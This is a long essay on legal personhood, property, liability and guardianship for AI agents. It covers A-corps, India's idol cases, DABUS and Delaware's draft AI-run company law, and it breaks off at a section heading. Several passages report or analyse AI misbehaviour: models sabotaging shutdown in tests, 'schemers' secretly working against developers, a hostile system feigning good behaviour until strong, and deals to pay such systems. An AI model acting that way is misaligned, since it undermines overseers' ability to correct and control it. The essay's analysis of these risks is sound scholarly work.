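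One proposal is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Every act on its behalf would carry a digital signature, which anyone dealing with it could check against a public register. The AI system in charge could give a copy of itself limited authority, for example to spend up to $100. If the signature was valid, the A-corp would be liable and could not escape by blaming a rogue copy, so a court would not have to count the AI systems inside it.

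Suing the account that an AI draws on is similar to suing a ship, because in both cases the defendant is whatever holds the value. This works well for compensation, since a victim doesn't need to know which of 18 copies of the AI made the mistake if they all draw on one account.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to solve the problem of deterrence. An AI system that controls an A-corp would share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others might waste the A-corp's money. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single agents with consistent aims. Nobody has tried such an arrangement, however, and human companies face similar pressures, yet some with disloyal managers last for decades.

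The A-corp would not have helped much in their own story, since an agent that slips into someone else's network has no reason to show its credentials. They accept that voluntary registration would fail in such cases, and propose eventually making it compulsory for AI systems that act in public. Businesses would have to verify an agent's credentials, as banks verify their customers. Because every A-corp would need a known human owner, this amounts to banning ownerless agents. Leibo and colleagues are instead trying to give the victims of such agents a remedy.

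A bill that Argentina's government put before the country's legislature on 29 May 2026 would allow a new type of business, "Automated Companies", with only AI agents in charge, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

### What a court could seize

Suppose an AI agent that sells goods online defrauds its customers of $2 million. It has a registered deposit of $500,000, a bank balance of $300,000 and $100,000 of unused credit with a cloud company. It runs on a model that anyone can download.

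| Asset | Worth to the victims | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registered deposit | $500,000 | Cannot lawfully trade until somebody replaces it |
| Bank account | Up to $300,000, if the court freezes it in time | Loses its working capital |
| Computing contract | Up to $100,000, if the provider gives refunds | Stops, unless it can run elsewhere |
| Model weights | Nothing | None, if it can download them again |
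| Memory and customer records | Probably little, and privacy law may prevent a sale | Loses its history, unless it has a backup |
| Registration | Nothing, unless somebody else can buy it | Loses access to anyone who checks the register |

At best the victims recover $900,000, or 45% of their loss. If the agent empties its account first and the cloud company refuses a refund, they recover only the deposit, or 25%. The deposit is the only asset they can count on, because the agent never controls it.

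The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are a poor substitute for a ship as property to seize and sell. Nobody will pay for weights that are free to download. The weights of a leading commercial model are valuable, but they belong to the developer, and the agent's operator only pays to use them. A court could not sell them to pay the operator's debts unless the developer was also liable.

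Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court would seize the agent's registered title, meaning its right to operate. This could be valuable if a buyer could take it over, like a taxi licence. They also consider making agents' identities non-transferable, so that a sanctioned agent cannot buy a clean record. That is a good reason to forbid sales, but revoking a registration would then punish the agent without compensating anybody.

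Hadfield and colleagues discuss freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, and warn that strict controls could push agents towards cryptocurrency. A court can seize cryptocurrency held by an exchange that obeys its orders, but cannot easily seize it from a wallet when only the agent has the key.

### Whether property would deter an AI

In the proposals above, an AI agent has property so that its victims can be paid. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that property could also make AI systems less dangerous. They consider future systems that match human abilities and pursue goals that people do not share. Humans and these systems would have reason to fear each other, a situation Salib and Goldstein model as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trying to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

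In their view, a rule against needlessly harming AI systems would change little. They would let these systems own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefit both sides over a long period. Neither side would risk much on any one deal, but a side that attacked the other would lose all the later ones.

Leibo and colleagues use the argument to support ordinary legal sanctions, since an AI system without property has nothing to lose. Suppose an agent could steal $500,000, with an even chance of getting caught. If it were caught, a court would recover the stolen money and take all the agent's own assets.

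**Expected gain = (chance of escape × sum stolen) − (chance of capture × assets the court can take)**

With no assets, the agent gains $250,000 on average by stealing. If it has $1 million of its own, it loses $250,000 on average by stealing, so it should stay honest. But if it first moves $600,000 to a hidden copy that shares its goals, the court can seize only $400,000, and the agent again gains from stealing, by $50,000 on average. Deterrence therefore depends on the same records of copies and transfers that victims need to collect their money.

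It also assumes that the agent responds to such calculations. Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty can work on an agent without feelings, as long as the agent pursues a goal and recognises that it needs money and computing power to do so. They compare a stolen copy of a model's weights, with no computer to run it, to DNA in a test tube. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. This is some evidence that models can take penalties into account, though an agent at work would have to discover the penalty for itself and believe that a court would enforce it.

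Seizing one copy of an AI agent may not deter it if it has others. Arbel and colleagues cite tests that Palisade Research published in July 2025, in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those models resisted more often when Palisade told them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. If losing one of several copies does little to deter an agent, taking its money may work better.

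In an A-corp, however, the money ultimately belongs to the human owner, who could withdraw it all and close the company. A fine harms the AI system only to the extent that it needs the money for its task. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and suggest that an owner might find it worthwhile to pay the system a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. Salib and Goldstein's proposal avoids the problem by giving the property to the AI system, which is a much larger step.

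A more worrying objection is that property would also give a hostile system the means to do harm. It might behave well for years while it grew rich, then turn on people once it was strong enough. Arbel and colleagues answer that a system with legal ways to earn money has less reason to seek it secretly, that courts can confiscate what they can see, and that other AI systems with a stake in trade would help to defend the legal order. Their answer is persuasive while courts are stronger than the systems they sanction, but the objection concerns a system that has become stronger than the courts, when a threat to confiscate its assets may no longer be credible.

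*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI system ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and making that ownership as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. A court could then take neither, even if the system had caused great harm. It might still take any surplus money, just as it can take a debtor's savings but not a kidney. But inalienable ownership would be hard to reconcile with the strongest sanction that Leibo and colleagues propose, which is revoking the system's right to run.

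## Proposals to give an AI a human guardian

An AI system that could own property or be sued would still need a human to act for it, as an idol does, unless the law let it act alone. Some writers would treat AI systems like idols, while others think the comparison counts against making an AI system a legal person.

### An AI as inventor and patent holder

Stephen Thaler built an AI system called DABUS and named it as the inventor in patent applications around the world, including one for a food container. Ganguli (2024), in *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a ‘juridical person’*, recounts how the applications fared. Courts and patent offices in Europe, Australia and the United States refused them because an inventor had to be human. The UK Supreme Court added in 2023 that owning DABUS did not by itself entitle Thaler to the patents. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent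 office does not examine the substance of applications. India's patent office objected in 2021 that DABUS was not a person, and that application was still pending in March 2024.

Ganguli, an Indian patent consultant, thinks the Ayodhya judgment offers a way around the objection. There, the Supreme Court of India explained that the law creates legal persons, such as idols, companies and ships, for particular purposes. India's Patents Act defines "person" only as including the government, and does not limit the word to human beings. Ganguli argues that if Indian law recognised an autonomous AI system as a juristic person, the system could be both the inventor and the applicant.

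The tax case about the Naskar family's deities gives him some support. The Supreme Court held that "individual" in a tax statute included a deity, so Indian judges do not always limit ordinary words for people to human beings. But the deities were already legal persons with an income, and the judges only had to decide whether the tax applied to them. DABUS is not a legal person, and a loose definition in the Patents Act cannot make it one.

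The Ayodhya judgment supports Ganguli's argument less than he suggests. He reports that the court held that a new legal person receives only the rights that serve the purpose of creating it. An idol is a legal person so that land given for worship has a lasting owner. *Juristic Personhood and Property* (Singh, 2025) also links the idol's status to the governance of Hindu property. DABUS has no worshippers, and Thaler is the person most likely to benefit from its patents. Ganguli mentions that Ram's birthplace was also a plaintiff, but not that the court refused to treat it as a legal person.

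The idol cases are also about ownership, which doesn't require the owner to do anything. An idol can own land while humans collect the rent. Inventing is an activity, so these cases could at most support letting an AI system hold a patent that somebody had assigned to it, as companies do, rather than calling it the inventor.

Thaler might not like the rules that would come with the comparison with idols. A shebait cannot give the idol's property away, and can sell it only out of need or for the idol's benefit. If an Indian court recognised DABUS as a person and Thaler as its manager, and Thaler then transferred a DABUS patent to himself for nothing, anyone who could sue on DABUS's behalf would have a good case for getting it back. Ganguli does not settle who would act for the system, and leaves liability to future legislation.

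It would be simpler to let a human claim the invention. The UK Supreme Court remarked that the case might have ended differently if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool. In 2021 a German court let an application name a human inventor "who caused" DABUS to generate the invention, but it rejected this solution in 2023.

### Whether robots are like idols or chimpanzees

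In 2017, the legal scholar S. M. Solaiman argued against personhood for robots by comparing them with corporations, idols and chimpanzees. In his view, a legal person must be able to exercise rights and perform duties, and must have some awareness of them. He argued that corporations and idols meet these requirements through the humans who run them, but that chimpanzees do not. New York judges had refused to order the release of two chimpanzees from a university laboratory because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, despite expert evidence that they are self-aware. Solaiman thought robots were more like chimpanzees because they can act but, unlike companies with their directors and shareholders, have no humans within them.

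He is right that an idol depends on its manager, but he treats the idol's rights and duties as the manager's own. The Indian cases contradict this. A worshipper recovered the Kanpur idol's house after the manager had sold it, which would have been impossible if the manager had owned the idol's rights. Debts that one manager properly incurs for an idol also bind the next manager.

Another problem with his comparison is that, if having a manager is enough to make a statue a legal person, a legislature could make a robot or even a chimpanzee one by appointing a manager for it. According to BOOM's *Do Deities Have Rights?*, in 2018 the High Court in Uttarakhand declared the entire animal kingdom to be legal persons. Solaiman's test is therefore a better description of how New York judges reason than of what a legal system can do.

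Solaiman's practical argument is stronger. The Caravan's *False Idols* calls juristic personhood a privilege that states and courts grant because it is socially useful, and Solaiman saw little use in granting it to robots. The people behind a robot would still have to pay for any damage unless the robot earned money of its own. He preferred to hold suppliers or users liable, with compulsory insurance for accidents that nobody could explain. His argument is weaker for an AI agent that earns its own income, but the proceeds from most AI systems still go to somebody else.

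### Owning an AI and being its guardian

A developer that called itself the guardian of its AI system would accept much stricter limits than an owner has. Leibo and colleagues describe ownership as a set of rights over a thing, usually including the right to sell, change or destroy it. A guardian must act for the ward's benefit.

| Decision | An owner | A guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the system down for good | Can do it to save money | Needs a reason connected with the system's interests or purpose |
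| Retraining it | Can give it new goals | Cannot do it merely for personal gain |
| Spending its earnings | Can keep them | Holds them for the system, apart from any agreed fee |
| Paying for harm it causes | Pays personally if liable | Pays from the system's assets, and personally if at fault |

Lord Shaw held in the Mullick case that a custodian has no power to destroy an idol. The same rule would be awkward for software that developers replace every few months, and dangerous if it stopped a guardian from shutting down a system that was harming people. A guardianship statute would have to allow shutdowns for safety, and probably also when a system becomes obsolete.

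It would also have to explain what the guardian is protecting. If an AI system has no welfare of its own, in Kurki's sense, its guardian could only serve a purpose that humans had written down, such as running a dispute service fairly. The guardian would then be more like the trustee of a charity than the guardian of a child.

Neither arrangement guarantees that a victim gets paid, because an owner or guardian might claim, as Leibo and colleagues warn, that they neither controlled nor foresaw the harm. A legislature could remove that defence by making them liable even when they are not at fault, as the law often does with people who keep dangerous animals. Owners might accept this because they keep the profits, but few people would agree to be guardians on those terms.

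### When the sponsor disappears

The law could require every AI system to have a sponsor, a human or company that owns it or acts as its guardian. Delaware's draft law would similarly require each AI-run company to have a human or organisation as its "member". Leibo and colleagues think such a requirement would fail when it was most needed, because the AI could keep running after its sponsor died, hid or denied having any control over it.

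Leibo and colleagues allow that an ownerless AI system might have a lawful use. Businesses might come to rely on one to settle their disputes and keep using it after its owner died. It could work well for years and become harmful only when the system or the world changed. They compare ownerless systems to escaped slaves, whom courts treated as partial persons to assign responsibility for what they did. They conclude that the law needs a default status for the AI system itself.

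There are at least three ways to repair the sponsor requirement without doing this.

Under compulsory succession, each sponsor would have to name a replacement in advance, as the founder of an endowment can name a line of shebaits. The replacement would have to consent and to hold the passwords needed to control the agent. This deals with most cases in which a sponsor dies. Succession can still fail, as in Indian law, where a shebait may die without naming a successor and the next heir may be a child. A company would be a safer replacement than a relative, although it could also fail.

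A public guardian, a government office that takes over when nobody else will, could cover the remaining cases. It would need money and the technical means to control the agent. If there were 50,000 registered agents, 1% of them lost their sponsors each year, and closing down each of those properly cost $10,000, the office would need $5 million a year, or $100 per registered agent. It would also need protection from liability, or officials might resist the job, as Uttarakhand's government did over the Ganga.

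Automatic shutdown is the cheapest of the three. The sponsor would have to confirm regularly, perhaps every month, that they were still in charge, and the cloud company would suspend the agent if no confirmation arrived. This works even if nobody notices that the sponsor has died. But it does not compensate anybody the agent has already harmed, and the shutdown itself could cause harm. Leibo and colleagues point out that an AI system might become as hard to remove as a bank that is too big to fail, for example because it directs financial transactions or regulates a supply chain.

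These measures would work best together. A missed confirmation could suspend an ordinary agent, and the public guardian could then have 90 days to install the named successor or close the agent and pay its debts. Alexander and colleagues note that an AI system can go offline temporarily without permanent harm, so suspension would be fairly safe even for a system with interests of its own. If an agent ran something essential, the public guardian would have to keep the agent going until a replacement was ready. The receivers at Mathura's temples show the risk of paying such a caretaker for as long as the job lasts.

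These measures would not catch a sponsor who deliberately hides, because that person could automate the monthly confirmation, or never register the agent and run it on a private computer. Making the agent a legal person would not catch them either, because someone who evades the sponsor rule would probably also evade a rule to register the agent as a person. A court could still seize any money it found, just as it can sell a ship that nobody defends. Leibo and colleagues are right that a sponsor requirement needs a backup, but the backup does not have to be personhood.

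### Humans who exercise an AI's rights

Alexander and colleagues ask which kind of personhood would suit advanced AI systems if the law stopped treating them as objects. One option is "fictional" personhood, the kind that companies have. A legislature would create a new legal entity connected with an AI system, and human officers would hold and exercise its rights. The officers could own property, make contracts and sue on the system's behalf. The AI system itself would remain an object, as Alexander and colleagues think the river does in New Zealand and the idol does in India.

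This has the practical advantage that nobody would have to settle which copy or version counts as the AI system. Whoever drafted the entity's charter could list the software, hardware and outputs it covered.

The main drawback, in their view, is that the entity and the AI system would be separate. They compare the two to a grandfather and his art supply business. If a court dissolves the business, he remains a person. He can also run the business because he is a person, whereas an AI system that was still legally an object would have no right to control the entity created in its name. A state could also take away the entity's rights for policy reasons, and some rights, such as the vote, do not suit companies.

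Alexander and colleagues also reject a version in which the officers would have to listen to the AI system and comply with its requests. They see a contradiction in requiring officers to listen to something that cannot speak in law. The contradiction is not obvious, because a company's charter can require its directors to follow a share index or a safety sensor, and nobody thinks the sensor is speaking in law. A charter could likewise require officers to record an AI system's requests and give reasons for refusing them, although it is much harder to know how much weight the requests deserve.

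For a small class of future, humanlike systems, Alexander and colleagues prefer "legal identity", the status that human beings have. The state would recognise the AI system itself as a person, perhaps through something like birth registration. The system would hold basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, that a government could not withdraw merely because they had become inconvenient. Presumably it would need a guardian only if, like a child, it lacked the capacity to act for itself. Alexander and colleagues would continue to treat the systems of 2025 as objects.

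They argue that this would keep the law consistent, and their argument does not depend on AI systems being able to suffer. They expect people to want to marry their robots, leave them money or set them free, and they think the legal categories of object and company do not fit such cases. But a legislature could refuse to recognise these marriages and still have consistent laws. Justice Chandrachud accepted in the Sabarimala case that a deity might be a person for some purposes without having constitutional rights, and Indian property law remained workable. If AI systems turn out to have interests, the better argument for giving them legal identity is that a human officer might ignore those interests.

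### Promises that depend on a trusted person

Some AI safety researchers want to pay AI systems for good behaviour. A system whose goals conflict with its developer's might agree to stop sabotaging work, or to reveal its goals, in return for money to spend later. But it has little reason to agree if it cannot enforce the promise of payment, and only a legal person can enforce a contract.

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests a way around this that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer makes an ordinary contract with a person whom the AI system trusts. That person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay them if the system behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably. The trusted person then promises the AI system that they will spend the money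 as it asks. The law enforces the developer's promise to pay, but the AI system has to rely on the trusted person's character to see that the money is spent as promised.

The trusted person has a good reason to sue a developer that refuses to pay, because the money would legally be theirs, but this also means they could keep it for themselves. By contrast, a shebait who keeps an idol's rents can be sued on the idol's behalf.

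Nardo's answer is to spread the deal among several people, preferably in different countries. Suppose the payment is $1 million and each trusted person has an independent 80% chance of keeping their word. With one person, the AI system has a 20% chance of getting nothing. If five people receive $200,000 each, that chance falls to about 0.03%, while the average payment stays at $800,000.

Spreading the deal across more people does not help if the developer never signed the contracts. A commenter on Nardo's proposal pointed out that a developer controls what its system sees and could fake the arrangement. If the AI system thinks there is an even chance of this, the expected payment falls to $400,000 however many people are involved. Nardo had no clever solution, but thought the deal would be more believable to a system that could browse the internet freely, because a video call with a well-known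 person is harder to fake than an email. Such a system is also harder to monitor.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a foundation instead. "Schemers" are AI systems that secretly work against their developers. The developer would donate money to the foundation for a particular system, and trustees would decide with the system how to use the money. Most of it would probably stay invested until people could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal. The system would then have to trust the trustees more than the developer.

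The trustees could not do anything illegal or dangerous to humanity, even if the system wanted it. That limit is clearly necessary, but it means they would judge the system's requests as well as represent it. Redwood wants the law to bind the trustees as far as possible, but concedes that this may be hard because the legal system was not designed for such a foundation. Someone other than the AI system would need the right to sue trustees who broke their promises.

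Developers have already tried small payments. Alexander and colleagues mention a pilot project in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish donated to a charity that Anthropic's AI model Claude had "chosen". This shows that people will keep a promise to an AI system when it costs them little, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if the sum were large or the system's request annoyed them.

Critics of Nardo's proposal also worried about how the humans would behave. One feared that people would feel most indebted to the systems that were best at manipulating them, and that individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. A foundation with published rules would reduce the second risk, since a researcher would have no authority to promise anything.

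### A developer that speaks for its own system

The developer is the obvious guardian for an AI system because it understands the system best and controls the computers, but it also has more conflicts of interest than most shebaits. A system that works without pay, accepts retraining and never objects to being replaced is cheaper to run, so a developer has reason to report that its system has no interests. If the system has caused an expensive accident, however, the developer could gain by claiming that it does have interests, and might welcome a law that treats it as a separate person with its own small fund.

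Unlike an idol, which cannot contradict its shebait, an AI system can produce fluent statements about what it wants. These statements may not solve the problem that troubled the Privy Council in the Mullick case, because the developer trained the system to produce them. Judges face a milder form of this difficulty in custody disputes, where a child may repeat what a parent has coached it to say, but a developer has far more control over its system's answers than a parent has over a child's.

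Suppose there is an even chance that a system has some preference against being shut down. Its developer has trained it to answer that it doesn't mind. After this training, it gives that answer 99% of the time if it really has no such preference, and 95% of the time if it has one. The chance that it has no objection, given the reassuring answer, is

**0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%**

The listener has learned almost nothing from the answer. If the developer had left the subject out of training, and the figures were 90% and 30%, the same answer would raise the chance to 75%. A guardian therefore needs to know how the developer trained the system before giving the system's statements much weight.

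Statements that go against the developer's interests deserve more attention, because the developer is less likely to have trained the system to make them. They may still mislead, since a model trained on thousands of stories about robots that long for freedom may produce a request for freedom because it fits the story. Redwood Research expects some systems to offer a deal for no particular reason, and others to make a deal in one conversation and ignore it in the next.

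A guardian could check whether the system's answers stay the same when questions are reworded, compare the system before and after the relevant training, and offer it choices in which it has to give something up. These tests would be more informative than a single interview, though a system that was trying to deceive its guardian might pass them. They also require access that only the developer can give.

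A developer that is also an AI system's guardian would have to decide when to lie to its ward. Developers have reasons to deceive AI systems, for example to test how a system behaves when it believes that nobody is watching. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses such reasons, along with policies that would make promises to AI systems more believable.

### Whether a disinterested next friend could help

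A disinterested next friend, like the one the Privy Council wanted for the Mullicks' idol, could represent an AI system in court, for example if its developer planned to delete it after promising not to. The court would first have to order the developer to keep an unaltered copy of the system and its training records. Otherwise the developer could retrain the system during the case until it no longer objected to being deleted.

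Choosing the guardian is difficult. The developer should not do it, because the guardian may have to criticize the developer. Nardo would let the AI system suggest people it trusts, which respects any preferences it has, but the developer could train it to suggest people friendly to the developer. Volunteers would come forward, as worshippers do for idols. Some would care about AI systems, and others would want publicity or have a grudge against the developer. A court could choose from a list of qualified people with no financial ties to any developer, and hear objections from the developer and the system.

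Payment creates similar problems. If the developer pays the next friend directly, it can reward one who stays quiet with more work. If the payment comes out of the AI system's fund, a long case may use up the money the next friend is supposed to protect. A levy on all developers, which the court would pay out as a fixed fee for each case, avoids both problems. The Crown's funding of the Whanganui River's representatives is a partial precedent. Developers would object to paying for lawsuits against themselves, so the levy would have to be compulsory.

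Even a well-chosen next friend could not reliably tell what an AI system wants, or whether it wants anything. But they could check whether a developer had signed the contract it described to the system, whether the promised money existed and whether anyone had spent it on something else. An accountant could do much of this checking, and a court could order it without first deciding whether the system was a person.

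## Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI agents

Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Under Delaware's draft law, an AI agent would run an artificial intelligence company (AIC), but the legal person would be the company and not the AI system. One human or organisation, called the member, would own the company, fund it and bring its lawsuits.

Delaware's AI commission set up a subcommittee to plan a trial of AI agents in corporate governance after the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The resulting draft of *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) is dated 2 June 2026. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

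Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

### The case for a new kind of company

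The main public defence of the AIC is *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), by John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the scheme with industry. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on autonomous commerce would fail because the technology already exists, and that giving an agent a legal form would make its conduct traceable and give victims a defendant. Without that legal form, they warn, the business will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

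Existing law is unclear on whether an AI agent can start or run a company by itself. Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly bar a company run by an AI agent alone. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that an agent probably could not start an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) because of the "human touches" involved, GovTech reported.

The argument about accountability is weaker than the argument for clearer rules. A business that uses an AI agent can already be sued if the agent breaks a contract or injures somebody. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, complained that no clear party is responsible for agents' mistakes. His example was Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving agents access to stock-trading platforms, but the bank and its customers would be easy to find. An AIC would place a new company between its owner and a victim, which would help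 the victim only if the company had money and kept good records. People who want to stay anonymous would be unlikely to apply for a trial program in which officials ask about their criminal convictions and can audit their files.

Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new kind of company "a huge benefit". AICs would add little at first. Each would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so 10,000 of them would bring in $10 million a year, about 0.5% of what companies pay now.

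### The agent, the member and the member representative

The AIC's manager is an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent can make contracts for the company and must keep a signed record of everything it does. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business personally and choose a new agent within 30 days.

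The agent owns nothing. The draft defines it as a "person" only in its role as manager, so that rules about what a person knows or signs can apply to it. Kurki would probably not call the agent a legal person, since the member can replace it at will.

An AIC could not easily escape liability by blaming its software. The law would presume that the company knows whatever its agent knows or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Courts would not have to work out whether the agent's knowledge counts as the company's, as judges had to do for an investment manager and his employer in *Meridian*. But the presumptions may be too broad, because a large language model can derive many facts that it never considers while doing a particular job.

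Each AIC must have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust of certain kinds. An AIC cannot be a member of another AIC, so AI-run companies could not own one another in a chain. During the trial, only organisations could apply, so individuals could not yet be members.

A member that is an organisation needs a living person, called a "member representative", to act for it. The job is light, and involves receiving copies of legal papers and accepting the authority of Delaware's courts. The draft places the duties of loyalty and care on the member, not on the representative, who would not be liable for the company's debts. In practice, the representative could be a junior employee who forwards the papers.

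An AIC would receive lawsuits through a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers on a company's behalf. The agent must have a staffed office in Delaware and serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs. If a claimant cannot deliver papers there, the Secretary of State can accept them, so a victim would always have an address to use.

### A supervised trial

At first, AICs would be allowed only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state excuses participants from some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members would choose the participants. An applicant would have to describe the risks to customers and outsiders, show that it can shut the agent down, and list the Delaware rules it wants to be exempt from. The agency in charge of a rule could refuse the exemption, and criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full.

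An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough" and said he did not expect any company to try.

The draft's definitions set a tighter limit, since a participant may test its product only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity and not an individual. On this wording, an AIC could not sell to ordinary consumers during the trial. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. A similar shop in the Delaware trial would have to turn away individual shoppers.

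That is a sensible precaution, since businesses are usually better able than consumers to judge a risky supplier. But the drafters may not have intended it, because they also require each AIC to tell customers where to take consumer complaints. Callahan said the problem he wanted to solve affected "ordinary Delawareans", and a trial without them would give legislators little evidence about how such people would fare.

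The trial would run for 30 months, and no single test could last more than 24. The Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it. If the governor signed it on 1 July 2027 and officials took the full six months the draft allows for preparation, the trial would open on 1 January 2028 and end on 1 July 2030, the day the Act expired. The committee's final report could arrive as late as 1 January 2031. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators "a full record" to guide their decision, but legislators might have to decide before the final report arrived. The draft allows the committee to publish interim reports, and it could be changed to require one.

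Much of the evidence would also stay private, because records that participants give to regulators are exempt from public disclosure. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions on whom to admit. Patibanda-Sanchez, who has promoted the AIC, would chair the committee as Secretary of State and set the minimum capital. The Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court would also be a member. But the Court of Chancery would decide customers' disputes with AICs, and the Supreme Court hears appeals from that court. The Chief Justice could send a substitute, but leaving judges off the committee would be simpler.

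On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to ask for documents about the plan. Comer complained of a "lack of transparency" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. He wanted details of safety assessments and of industry's involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting states' AI initiatives. The governor's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter.

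Comer's question about industry is fair. The head of Norm Ai and the official who would supervise the trial wrote the public case for the AIC together. In April, when the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, Meyer answered "On it!" and linked to the project. But Spotlight Delaware found no clear evidence that a large company or lobbying group had asked for it.

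### The member's liability

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that businesses would join the trial to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Section 81-303 contains the shield. As in an ordinary company, the AIC alone owes its debts, and the member does not have to pay them merely because it is the member. A victim also cannot sue the member on the theory that the AIC was its tool or agent, as long as the AIC had enough capital when the harmful act took place.

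The member would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft counts a violation as willful even if the person only should have known that the law prohibited such conduct, so some careless members would be liable too. The member would also be liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, nevertheless told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, TechSpot reported.

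Baker's criticism is hard to reconcile with sections 81-402 and 81-403. These sections require the member to put in enough cash at the start and to add more whenever the AIC needs it to remain "adequately capitalized". The member owes this money to the AIC, but a creditor can enforce the obligation on the AIC's behalf.

To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, with enough capital for its line of work. It must hold cash at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State will set, and it must meet this condition:

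**Total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital**

Liabilities include contingent debts, which may or may not fall due, so a pending lawsuit could require the member to add money before any judgment.

### A loss of $3 million

The draft gives no figure for the minimum capital, so suppose it is $500,000. A member forms an AIC to manage stock for wholesalers and puts in a few dollars more than the minimum, as the condition requires. The agent makes a careless mistake, and a customer wins damages of $3 million. There was no fraud, and the work was within the company's stated purpose.

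The AIC now owes $3 million and has $500,000. It needs assets of just over $3.5 million to be adequately capitalised, so the member must add $3 million, and the customer can sue to make the member pay it in. The AIC then pays the customer in full. If the member dissolves the company, it gets back the remaining $500,000. The member has lost $3 million, the same as if there had been no shield.

A member would have good arguments against this reading. Section 81-303 protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The same section tests the AIC's capital at the time of the harmful act, which would hardly matter if the member had to cover every later loss. Another section caps a member's liability to creditors of a dissolved AIC at the amount the member received after the dissolution. Zeberkiewicz has also said the AIC should protect its owner "like any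 limited liability company".

The customer has the better argument on the wording. The member "must" add whatever capital is necessary, and creditors can enforce this duty. Their right to do so would be of little use if the duty ended as soon as the company suffered a large loss. Section 81-303 protects the member only from liability that arises "solely" from being a member, whereas the duty to add capital comes from a separate rule. On this reading, the section protects the member only in form, because the customer cannot sue the member for the debt itself but can make a solvent member supply the money to pay it. Unlike a shipowner's liability, the duty has no upper limit.

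A court might still side with the member, given the drafters' evident purpose. The outcome would also depend on who the member was. If the member was an LLC with only $200,000 left, the customer could collect at most that sum, because the LLC's own owners would not be liable either. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft sets no minimum for the member's own funds after that.

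| | Customer receives | Member loses |
|---|---|---|
| Court does not require more capital | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Court requires it, and the member can pay | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Court requires it, but the member has only $200,000 | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |

The shield would therefore be weakest for a large, solvent company and strongest for an owner who put an almost empty LLC between itself and the AIC. That is backwards if the purpose is to attract responsible businesses.

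Section 81-704 worsens the problem by requiring the AIC to reimburse a member for liabilities incurred in that role, except for breaches of the member's duties of loyalty and care or of the rules on taking money out. The exceptions do not cover the duty to add capital, so a member who paid $3 million under a court order could ask the AIC to pay it back. That would leave the AIC short of capital again and oblige the member to pay once more. The exceptions do not cover fraud against customers either. A judge would probably refuse to enforce reimbursement in either case, but the drafters could fix the problem with one sentence.

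Jenkins (2026) reported in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”* that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether the AIC would give owners the protection its drafters intend. The conflict between these sections is a good reason to share her doubt. Jenkins had a different concern, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI system in the *Terminator* films. The legislature could partly answer both objections by setting a definite limit, such as five times the minimum capital, and requiring insurance above it.

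### Who can go to court for the company

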